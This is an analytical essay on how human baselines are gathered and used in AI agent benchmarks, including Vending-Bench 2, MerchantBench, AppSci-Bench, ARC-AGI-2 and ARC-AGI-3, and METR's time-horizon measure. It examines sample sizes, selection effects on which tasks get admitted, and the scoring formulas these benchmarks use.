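Builders can make such scores easier to interpret by also reporting the result of doing nothing, which depends on how long the run lasts, and the result of a program that follows fixed rules. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues found that every model they tested finished with less cash than their rule-based program, so the simulation allows a better result than the models achieved. However, such a program, like a reference solution, may rely on its author's knowledge of the simulation, which the agents don't have.

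### The human references for Vending-Bench 2 and MerchantBench

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, simulates a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs also clarified the scoring criteria to specify exactly what to optimise, so the 2025 participant may have had a less clear goal. The participant's $844.05 is not comparable with scores on the new version.

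The human reference for the new version is Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,514.70, about a quarter of that. GPT-6 Sol was second with an average of $14,428 over six runs, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

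Epoch AI concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", but it bases that comparison on an estimate of what a strategy could earn rather than on results from human players. The estimate may be a sound guide to how much money a player can make in the simulation. Testing whether people would discover and follow such a strategy would require recruiting them to play, and one full simulated year would take about 27 hours at the 2025 participant's pace.

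A new human run would also be harder to match with the models' conditions, because some models may have read about the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which placed 12th. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The 2025 participant had to discover how customers behaved by selling to them. The model therefore started with prior knowledge of the task, though this evidently didn't guarantee a high score, and it also treated genuine setbacks, such as a supplier's closure, as traps.

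People did complete a full simulated year for *MerchantBench*, a benchmark from July 2026 in which the agent runs an online shop. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) recruited three participants who had never run an e-commerce business. Each used a dashboard to complete one run over five calendar days. The shop starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a RMB 1,000 deposit, and the score is its final net assets.

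| Shop operator | Runs | Mean final net assets |
|---|---|---|
| People without e-commerce experience | 3, one per person | RMB 217,610 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes agent software (best model result) | 3 | RMB 59,460 |
| Rule-based program | 3 | RMB 24,480 |

At least one of the three people must have reached the human mean, so a newcomer can earn far more in this simulation than the best model setup did on average. This is much stronger evidence than the Vending-Bench run, because the participants finished the whole year and the gap is large. The people also acted in every one of the 730 decision periods, whereas several models gradually stopped managing their shops. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods.

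Three people are still too few to establish what newcomers typically earn, and the dashboard may account for some of their lead. The models used text-based tools, and their results depended heavily on the software around them. Qwen3.7-Max averaged RMB 20,660 with a simpler agent program called ReAct and nearly three times as much with Hermes. A convenient dashboard could plausibly make a substantial difference to a person too.

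The gap may also have narrowed since July. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged RMB 52,930 with Hermes. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and earned 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2.

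## AppSci-Bench: two participants for each task, with AI assistance allowed

In *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2026, the solver builds an AI agent for a business, and the benchmark scores the agent on cases the solver has not seen. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, which gives a first indication of how much people's results differ. They could use an AI coding assistant, so a good score shows what a person and a model can do together.

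One task is to build an agent that checks supplier invoices and flags any that a person should review. The solver starts with only a broad description and has to get the details from a simulated business user, a language model that has access to the company's policies but reveals specifics only when asked. The solver can also explore the company's data and services. Once the solver submits the agent, the benchmark closes the development environment, runs the agent on hidden cases in a new one, and scores it from 0 to 1. As in Vending-Bench, there is no pass mark.

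### The 14 human attempts

The two participants on each task worked independently, and neither had written the task. Like the AI systems, they could question the business user and use the development environment. They could run a conformance test of the agent's connection to the marking system, but had no access to the benchmark's repository. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model. Afterwards they rated the task's difficulty from 1 to 5.

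AppSci-Bench compares these attempts with the mean of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone. The model ran in AppSci-Agent, the benchmark's own agent software, with limits of three hours and 40 turns. Counting only successful attempts did not raise the model's averages, which are the same in the main results, where an unusable agent scores zero.

| Task | Human scores | Requirements obtained | Rounds of questions | Opus 4.8 mean | Difficulty |
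|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99, 0.99 | 92%, 92% | 26, 5 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Customer calls | 0.74, 0.45 | 60%, 33% | 21, 17 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Contract review | 0.66, 0.43 | 100%, 100% | 33, 22 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Slides | 0.64, 0.43 | 88%, 88% | 25, 22 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Airline service | 0.68, 0.56 | 100%, 90% | 19, 37 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Customer records | 0.70, 0.51 | unknown, 100% | unknown, 10 | 0.65 | 4 |
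| Banking service | 0.21, 0.09 | 92%, 46% | 30, 19 | 0.09 | 5 |

"Requirements obtained" is the share of the necessary details that the solver got from the business user. Each row lists the higher score first, so the first scores on different tasks may belong to different people.

*AppSci-Bench* gives no completion times for people. If everyone kept to the soft limit, the 14 attempts took at most 56 hours in total, but the typical time per attempt is unknown. Opus 4.8's median time in AppSci-Agent was 13.4 minutes.

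### Agreement on invoices, disagreement on calls

Both participants scored 0.99 on the 60 hidden invoices. Two such scores are unlikely to be luck, because the solver has to get the rule for flagging an invoice from the business user, and the development data contain no examples of several kinds of fault. One participant went through 26 rounds of questions and the other 5, but both obtained 92% of the requirements.

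Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72 on this task with a spread of 0.38, which would fit two attempts near the human score and one far below it. The human scores make it very unlikely that the task is broken, as someone who saw only the poor attempt might suspect.

In the customer calls task, the finished agent reads a transcript, lists the next steps, the risks and the promises made to the customer, and classifies the customer's mood. These four parts count equally toward the score. The criteria are deliberately subjective, so a solver who doesn't ask about them has to guess. One participant obtained 60% of the requirements and scored 0.74, while the other obtained 33% and scored 0.45. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.64, so a baseline of one person could have made people look better than the model or much worse, depending on who took part.

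Asking better questions probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all the differences between participants. On contract review and slides, the two participants obtained the same share of the requirements, but their scores differed by more than 0.2.

### What the second participant adds

To analyse failures, AppSci-Bench sets a tentative cutoff for each task, from 0.30 for banking to 0.80 for invoices, and treats agents below it as low-scoring. The cutoffs aren't intended as pass marks, but applying them to the human scores shows how much the results can depend on who takes part. Both participants reached the cutoff on invoices and airline service, and neither did on banking. On each of the other four tasks, only one did.

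If the builders had recruited only one of the two people for each task, chosen at random, they would have had an even chance of seeing a failure on each of the four tasks that only one person solved, and only a 1 in 16 chance of seeing four successes. With two people per task, they found that six of the seven tasks had at least one success and that four of those six also had a failure.

It is unclear whether the banking task is solvable. The better participant's agent handled about a fifth of the 97 hidden cases, which suggests that those cases are solvable but doesn't show whether the rest are. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, provides better evidence than the participants do, because it scored at least 0.24 when working alone in Claude Code.

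### What two scores leave open

The two customer-call scores alone give a 95% interval for the average score of similar people that is wider than the full 0-to-1 scale. If we assume that people vary equally on every task, pooling the seven differences gives a standard deviation of about 0.13, which makes each two-person average accurate to within about 0.22. The identical invoice scores make that assumption doubtful, but even on this estimate, invoices are the only task where the gap between people and Opus 4.8 is larger than the uncertainty in the human average. Opus 4.8's own attempts also varied most on that task.

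The solve rate is just as uncertain, since two successes out of two are compatible with a rate as low as 15.8%.

Across the seven tasks, average human scores and Opus 4.8's average scores have a correlation of about 0.81, so the tasks that are hard for people may also be hard for the model. But the correlation depends heavily on banking, where both scored very low. Without banking, it drops to about 0.46. Even with all seven tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.97.

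Testing two people may also not show whether a low score is the fault of the task. On contract review, both participants obtained every requirement but scored only 0.66 and 0.43. The benchmark's builders used a language model to check whether the 50 hidden answers follow from the policy documents, and only 28 passed. The check may be wrong about some answers, but the builders found that the policies define violations more narrowly than the dataset that supplied the answers, which would limit anyone's score.

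Low scores on the contract task are also hard to interpret. One Opus 4.8 attempt scored 0.37 even though its finished agent never read the contracts, so a human score of 0.43 is weak evidence of competent contract review. AppSci-Agent hands the coding to a second agent, and its instructions left out the name of the field that contained each contract. The same fault affected 24 of the 42 attempts at this task by all models in AppSci-Agent, so it may explain part of the human lead over Opus 4.8 there.

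### What AI assistance does to the result

If a person and Claude Code produce a working invoice agent from the permitted information, the task is solvable from that information, no matter who wrote the code. Their success doesn't show that the person could have done it alone within four hours, because nobody attempted the tasks without access to an assistant. Participants could also choose how much to rely on it, so an attempt might be mostly the participant's work or almost entirely Claude's.

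It makes sense to allow assistance because many software developers now work with coding assistants. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *CentaurEval* that tests of a developer working in isolation no longer match the job. Banning assistance would also make the baseline more expensive, because people would have to write every program by hand. The saving matters most for very long tasks, where an assisted success may be the only evidence benchmark builders can afford that people can solve the task.

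The main objection is that the human and AI results are no longer independent, because Opus 4.8 could write the code for both. If it is good at invoices and bad at banking, both sets of scores could be high on invoice tasks and low on banking tasks. They would then correlate even if unaided people found quite different tasks hard. A low human score could also reflect a mistake by the assistant that the participant didn't catch.

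It is unclear whether the participants improved on what Claude Code would have done without them. AppSci-Bench also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 alone, three times per task, but reports the results using a stricter measure. It takes the lowest of the three scores for each hidden case, then averages over the cases. Each attempt's own average is therefore at least this high.

When Claude Code worked alone, without extra instructions to write tests and improve the agent, its lowest score on customer records was 0.74, higher than both human participants' scores. Its lowest scores on calls, contract review, slides and airline service were between 0.59 and 0.64, each higher than the weaker participant's score on that task. So on five of the seven tasks, at least one person with access to Claude Code scored lower than Claude Code did in any of its three attempts alone.

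The invoices task gives the strongest evidence that people contributed to the results, but that evidence is weak. Both participants scored 0.99, while one of the three unaided attempts broke the required output format and scored 0.13. If one attempt in three fails this way, two attempts would both avoid the problem 44% of the time, so the participants' success could easily be chance.

People were better at finding out what the business wanted. They obtained 83% of the requirements on average, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 in AppSci-Agent and 65% for Opus 5, the best model. They kept returning to the business user while they worked, whereas the agent tended to ask questions first and then build. When the benchmark's builders gave Opus 4.8 all the specifications at the start, its overall score on the strict measure rose by 6.8 points in one setting and 19.8 in another. They did not test whether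 these gains exceed the normal variation between attempts, but a person could plausibly help by asking good questions.

*AppSci-Bench* has results for the model alone and for people with access to the model, but none for people alone. Testing all three separately would give a clearer answer. Luo and colleagues did this with 45 experienced developers on programming problems. Developers working alone solved 18.89% of the problems, models alone solved 0.67%, and developers with an AI assistant solved 31.11%, so the assistant added about 12 percentage points to the developers' score. The exact figures don't carry over to other benchmarks, because the researchers kept only problems that models nearly always failed and designed them to be slow to solve by hand.

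Builders can also give everyone the same assistant and restrict what it does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a solver designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. Human experts and AI systems all describe their experiments to the same coding agent, which runs on Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. The experts may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Differences in score should therefore come mainly from the solver's decisions, although the experts' results don't show what they could do without a coding agent. Even with the agent doing the coding, an average expert run cost $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5.

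### Comparison points and best attempts

*AppSci-Bench* treats each human attempt as a comparison point rather than a gold solution. Apart from the two invoice attempts, none scored above 0.74. Participants said their most common mistake was proceeding with an unverified assumption or incomplete information, and several said the lack of labelled test examples made the work hard. The scores show what these people achieved in a limited time, and better solutions may well exist. On slides, for instance, Opus 4.8's average was higher than both human scores.

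Jaffe and Sherburn also had at least two experts on each task, but used the best attempt as the human baseline. This sets a higher standard for the models and reduces the effect of one expert performing poorly. It also makes the baseline depend on how many people took part, because another expert can raise the best score but can't lower it.

The result of the comparison with Opus 4.8 depends on which human attempts count. Opus 4.8 scores 0.54 on average over the seven tasks. People are clearly ahead if the stronger attempt at each task counts (0.66), slightly ahead if all attempts are averaged (0.58) and slightly behind if the weaker attempt counts (0.49). *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify summarizing human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. With only two attempts per task, evaluators can report both scores, as *AppSci-Bench* does.

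## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: at least two solvers for every task

AppSci-Bench reported both human scores on every task, even on the banking task, where both were low. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, instead tests candidate tasks on members of the public and keeps only those that at least two people solve. It can therefore state that people can solve 100% of the tasks, although no single person has necessarily solved them all.

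ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, consists of static puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is an agentic benchmark of 135 small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each environment has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

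In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public attempt each environment without having seen it before. An environment qualifies for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, complete every level.

### The test sessions

ARC Prize held 90-minute sessions several times a week at a test centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants received about $130, plus $5 for every environment they solved, and nobody told them the games were for testing AI. They played about nine environments per session and had one attempt at each. They could restart the current level, but not return to a level they had completed. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes on one environment and stopped them after 30.

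ARC Prize did not use data from online players for scoring, though it would have been cheaper to collect. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that someone who logs in to play may already have played the same game anonymously. Testing people at a test centre on unreleased games makes it much easier to be sure that an attempt is their first.

Lucky guesses are also less of a problem than in the StateSight cube puzzles. Before testing environments on people, the builders ran programs that pressed keys at random, aiming for levels that these programs would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. The easy opening levels can be exceptions. For example, random play solves the first level of the environment ls20 once in 355 tries. But a player has to complete every level, so if two people do, they almost certainly both worked out the game.

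An environment went back to its developer when fewer than two people solved it. The builders compared how many players had completed each level, since a level where most players stop may have an unclear mechanic or a sudden jump in difficulty. They then watched replays to see what the players had tried. On the public environment cd82, for example, ARC Prize found that two of the 11 players couldn't get past level 2, while most of the others finished the game. This suggests that the start is confusing, not that the whole game is too hard.

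*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants (ARC Prize's page on the human data gives 458), 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts. An attempt means more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes of play. That is about seven attempts per candidate, although the paper also states that exactly ten people tested each environment. The builders may have dropped some candidates early, or some plays may have been too short to count.

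The median time was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones, so at least half of the failures ended long before the 20-minute prompt. Participants had a reason to give up early, because when they were stuck they could earn more by moving on to an easier game. The builders excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, but milder rushing in the remaining sessions would still make the environments look harder than they are.

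Short tasks made testing on this scale affordable. At the lowest fee of $115, one session for each of the 486 participants would cost about $56,000 before bonuses. That is about $135 per candidate environment, far less than the cost of a single expert run on TasteVal.

### Solved by someone, by most people, or by one person

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments could mean any of three things:

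- someone has solved each environment;
- a typical person solves most of them;
- one person could solve them all.

The two-solver rule shows only that someone has solved each environment. Suppose four people attempt ten tasks, and two solve tasks 1 to 5 while the other two solve tasks 6 to 10. Every task then has two solvers, but each person scores only 50%.

The actual results for ARC-AGI-3 are close to this. ARC Prize published 342 human plays of the 25 public environments, with the number of people who solved each environment. The table shows six of them and the total for all 25.

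| Environment | Plays | Full solutions | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public environments | 342 | 145 | 42% |

The average solve rate is 45% if every environment counts equally. Only six of the 25 environments had a solve rate above 50%, so a typical participant would probably fail to finish most of them. The solve rate on the private environments, which ARC Prize uses for official AI scores, is probably lower because the builders intentionally made the public ones easier.

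Many of these failed attempts nearly succeeded. On bp35, only two people finished all nine levels, but four others completed eight. Requiring every level is strict, and the people who failed often understood much of the game.

Nobody has tested whether one person could solve all 135 environments, which would take 15 sessions at nine environments each. If success on each environment were independent of success on the others, a random participant would have about a one in five billion chance of solving all 25 public environments. That chance would rise to about 14%, the solve rate on the hardest environment (bp35), if everyone who solved it could also solve the rest. The true figure is probably in between, because some people are better at these games than others, but the totals for each environment aren't enough to work out where.

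The evidence for ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark from 2019, is more direct. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people attempted ARC-AGI-1's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. The 100% for the newer benchmarks is the share of tasks that met the admission rule rather than an individual's score, so it doesn't show that people found them easier than ARC-AGI-1.

### What counted as solved in ARC-AGI-2

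For ARC-AGI-2, 407 people attempted candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions with similar pay. A puzzle can have more than one test grid, and Chollet and colleagues counted each grid separately. Participants made 13,405 attempts at test grids, and 62% succeeded, so an average test-taker scored roughly 60% on the material tested. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless report that every task in the final benchmark had at least two solvers.

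The 62% includes many puzzles that the builders later rejected. For the remaining tasks, they report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. Grouping can make a large difference when the number of people varies between tasks. Suppose two people try one task and both solve it, while ten try another and five solve it. The average of the two tasks' solve rates is 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts, or 58%, succeeded. Between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, so a similar effect may explain part of the gap.

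*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, states that roughly 75% of participants solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. But that figure is an average across tasks, so on some tasks, most of the people who tried may have failed.

An ARC-AGI-2 task advanced if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts, which is a weaker rule than requiring two people to solve the whole task. About 68% of the tasks tested had only one test grid, so for those the two rules were equivalent. The rest had two or more. A task with two grids could advance without anyone solving both, if one person solved only the first and another solved only the second.

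This is less serious than it would be for hidden checks in software. All the test grids in a task follow the same rule, so a person who solves one has probably understood the rule and may have failed the other through a slip. But a builder can put a complication in the second grid that the examples don't explain, and a person's success on the first grid wouldn't reveal it.

Chollet and colleagues also state that two independent testers "completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. If that means every test grid, then two people solved each task in full. But their evidence is a chart of how many participants solved test grids, so the statement may be another description of the session results. When estimating each task's difficulty, they did use the stricter definition, counting only people who solved all its grids.

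The evidence for this claim is also strongest for the three evaluation sets, which the builders use to score AI systems. Chollet and colleagues write that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but they note that human testing did not fully cover the public training set.

### How very hard tasks get two solvers

The two-solver rule can admit a task that few people can solve, because a group of ten may include two of them by chance. Suppose 10% of the population can solve an environment and ten people attempt it independently. The probability that nobody succeeds is 0.9^10, or 0.35, and the probability that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 0.39. The probability that two or more succeed, and the environment qualifies, is therefore 0.26.

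| Share of people who can solve the environment | Probability of at least two solvers out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

The effect on a benchmark depends on how many very hard candidates there are. If a builder tests 100 environments that 10% of people can solve and 300 that half of people can solve, about 26 of the first group and 297 of the second will qualify, so about one in twelve admitted environments will be very hard for most people. ARC Prize tested 414 candidates and kept 135 environments, but it also rejected candidates for reasons other than difficulty, such as being too similar to another game, so we can't tell from these counts how many of the 135 are this hard.

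Repeated testing makes hard environments more likely to be accepted. If 10% of people can solve an environment, and after each failed round its developer makes a change that doesn't help and tests ten new people, the environment has a 46% chance of passing within two rounds and a 60% chance within three. The replays reduce this risk because they help the developer find the real obstacle. Testing more than ten people at once also makes hard environments more likely to pass. Twenty of the 25 public environments had more than ten plays, and with 14 players, as on bp35, an environment that 10% of people can solve gets at least two solvers 42% of the time.

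Selection also makes the admitted environments look easier than they are. If an environment with a true solve rate of 10% qualifies, it has 2.3 solvers out of ten on average, because the rule excludes every case with zero or one solver. Its observed solve rate would be about 23%, more than twice the true rate. To correct this, the builders would have to retest the admitted environments on new people and report only those results.

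This doesn't undermine the claim that the environments are solvable, because an environment that nobody can solve will never have two solvers, however many candidates the builders test. An environment is still solvable even if only 10% of people can solve it. ARC Prize's core claim is that at least two people on a panel of about ten beat each environment, and typically five or more did.

Many environments are also clearly not borderline. Twelve of the 25 public environments had six or more solvers. If only 10% of people could solve an environment, the probability of six or more successes out of ten would be about 1 in 7,000. But the number of solvers can be misleading without the number of players. lp85 had the most solvers, 15, but 54 people played it, so its solve rate was only 28%.

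The objection is stronger against the builders' description of the rule as an "easy for humans" threshold, because two solvers out of ten do not show that an environment is easy. Even without any selection, the exact 95% interval for the share of people who could solve it is 2.5% to 55.6%. With six solvers out of ten, the interval is 26.2% to 87.8%, which still does not establish whether most people could solve the environment.

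momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, an online post written soon after reading the paper, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the builders chose a measure that would guarantee the result. The complaint is partly right. The human figure is the share of environments that passed a filter, while the AI figure is one system's average score, so they don't belong on the same scale. momom2 also criticises the paper for not analysing the average human score, which matters more to a reader who wants to compare a model with a person.

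The filter widened the gap at launch, but a fairer human figure would still have left a large one. Even if only 10% of people could solve each environment, an average person would finish about 10% of them and complete some levels of others, while the best AI system scored 0.50%.

### How the same people set the AI scores

ARC Prize also uses the human sessions to score AI systems. A system's score depends on how many actions it used compared with the people who completed the same level, so completing a level doesn't guarantee full marks. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking between moves doesn't count.

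ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the human baseline for each level as the upper median of the action counts of everyone who completed it. This is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. To score an AI system on a level, ARC Prize divides the baseline by the system's action count and squares the result.

If four people complete a level in 18, 20, 30 and 45 actions, the baseline is 30, the third-lowest count. An AI system that takes 60 actions scores (30/60)², or 25%, on that level. If it scores 25% on each of the first four levels of a five-level game and never completes the fifth, it scores 16.7% for the game, because later levels count for more and the fifth has a third of the total weight. A system can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, but ARC Prize caps this bonus so that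 one shortcut can't dominate the result.

Squaring makes the score sensitive to which people took part. If the third-placed person had used 36 actions instead of 30, the same AI run would score 36% instead of 25%. A 20% higher baseline raises the score by 44%. Averaging over many levels will cancel some of these errors, but it won't correct for a general difference between these participants and other people.

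The baseline also determines when an AI system has to stop. To limit the cost of testing, *ARC-AGI-3* allows a system five times the human median number of actions on each level, which would be 150 in the example. A system that finished the level on its 150th action would score 4%, but one that needed another action would score zero and could not continue to the next level.

ARC Prize changed the baseline shortly after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize replaced it with the median on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). One reason was that a player's efficiency could depend on luck. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, so a baseline set by an unusually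 efficient player penalized everyone who chose differently.

In the example above, the old rule would have used the second-placed person's 20 actions, and the AI system would have scored 11% instead of 25%. So the new rule can more than double the score on a level. The two rules give the same baseline when only two or three people completed the level, because the upper median is then the second-best player. This is the case for the final level of five of the 25 public environments. Final levels carry the most weight, and on two of those five the baseline comes from the slower of only two people.

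ARC Prize says the scoring changes, including a higher cap on level scores, had a combined effect of about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. This changed the published AI scores but not the conclusion at launch, since the April edition of the paper, which uses the new baseline, lists no launch model above 0.50%. The same update replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions, so differences between older and newer scores on the public set may come from the games as well as the scoring.

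A score of 100% means matching the baseline on every level, which most participants did not do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, because it was arguing that the official test set-up understated what its models could do. The estimate is still plausible, because people finished 42% of their games, earned partial credit for levels in many others, and lost marks wherever they used more actions than the median.

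In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With preserved reasoning and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize summarises this as beating the "median tested human", but the median covers only people who completed the level, since the others have no final action count. That may be almost everyone who played an early level, but only two people out of ten or more on the last level of a hard environment. On such a level, Astra is being compared with the few people who could complete it. This makes its result more impressive than beating a typical participant, but the baseline is much less certain because it comes from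 so few people.

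## METR's task times: few people per task and only successes counted

ARC Prize sets its baseline using only the people who complete a level, and METR does something similar with task times. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then reports an AI system's *time horizon*, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon passes about half of the tasks that take successful people two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

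### From completion times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using three sets of tasks. HCAST has 97 programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. SWAA has 66 tasks that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. RE-Bench contains seven machine learning research problems.

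For HCAST and SWAA, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits roughly log-normal times because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average.

METR treats RE-Bench tasks differently, giving each a length of eight hours because participants had eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

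Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

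The people's times affect the result only through t, the task's recorded length. If every task took twice as long as recorded, the model's true horizon would also be twice as long.

### How many people timed each task

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to measure times for 148 of 169 tasks (elsewhere the paper counts 170). Researchers estimated times for the other 21, all from HCAST.

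That leaves about 76 HCAST tasks with measured times. METR had 286 successful attempts at them, or fewer than four per task on average, and some tasks had only one.

The evidence that the tasks are solvable is more complete than the evidence about their length. Kwa and colleagues report that every task was completed by at least one person, including the tasks whose lengths were estimated. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so METR left their times out. That is reasonable, since a colleague's time doesn't show how long an outsider would need. A colleague's success is also weaker evidence of solvability if it relied on inside knowledge.

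The longest tasks have the fewest measured times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the best current models, which pass nearly all of the short ones.

### Why counting only successes makes tasks look shorter

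METR paid participants bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others, so someone making slow progress could earn more by giving up or guessing and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this happened, and that leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are.

In an invented example, four engineers attempt the same task. The table shows how long each would need if they kept working.

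| Engineer | Time needed to finish | What the engineer does | Time METR would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | Finishes | 1 hour |
| B | 4 hours | Finishes | 4 hours |
| C | 8 hours | Gives up after 90 minutes | None |
| D | 8 hours | Gives up after 90 minutes | None |

The geometric mean of all four times is four hours. With only the two recorded times, it is two hours, so the task looks half as long as it is.

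Adding the 90-minute attempts to the average would make the error worse. The mean would fall to about 1.7 hours, because 90 minutes would be counted as the time C and D needed to finish. Statistical methods that treat such an attempt as "more than 90 minutes" would raise the estimate. But the usual ones assume that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how long they would have taken, and here C and D stop because they are slow.

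A time limit has a similar effect. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, which the online post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes as, in effect, a cut-off for most attempts. The post compares two hypothetical tasks, one with people's times spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100 hours. If nobody can work past eight hours, every recorded time for either task lies between one and eight hours, so both tasks are assigned about the same length.

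The geometric mean of times spread evenly between one and eight hours is about 4 hours, so both tasks would be recorded at about that length. Without the cut-off, the geometric mean would be 4.8 hours for the first task and 38.5 hours for the second. The recorded length is therefore nearly right for the first task but almost ten times too short for the second.

Counting the failures would distinguish the two tasks, since about 78% of people would finish the first within eight hours but only 7% would finish the second. But with three people per task, the second would have no successful time in about 80% of cases, so METR would have to estimate its length. The worst errors of this kind therefore come from the few very hard tasks that one unusually fast person happens to finish.

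Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successes. Measuring how the chance of success on every task rises with time would require far more attempts than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in a model, such as when someone gets bored, is interrupted or lacks the necessary expertise. The second reason is sound for those failures, but not when a person fails because the task requires a lucky guess, since a model faces the same problem. Kwa and colleagues expect the error from using only successes to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They conclude that they may be underestimating both the models' abilities and the pace of improvement.

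### A length without a successful baseline

The contributor's task shows how METR can estimate a task's length when no baseline attempt succeeds. The contributor had to recruit a tester, whose reported hours were the main evidence for the task's length. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor says they were honest themselves and trusts the tester, but objects to a payment scheme that rewards exaggeration.

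METR's data list the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If the easy version really is easier, at least one of those lengths must be badly wrong.

Dropping slow attempts tends to make measured tasks look too short, whereas a tester with a financial reason to report more hours would make an estimated task look too long. Some estimates may also contain the same error as the measured times, because METR partly based them on similar tasks that people had completed.

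When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the overall trend hardly changed. One explanation in the post is that the models of the time failed nearly all of these tasks, so their exact length didn't matter. With a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives a model a 9% chance of success on a 10-hour task and 5% on an 18-hour task. With a 12-hour horizon, the chances are 55% and 40%, so mistaking one length for the other has a much larger effect. The contributor warned that the errors might not stay harmless as models improved, and the warning matters more now that most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths.

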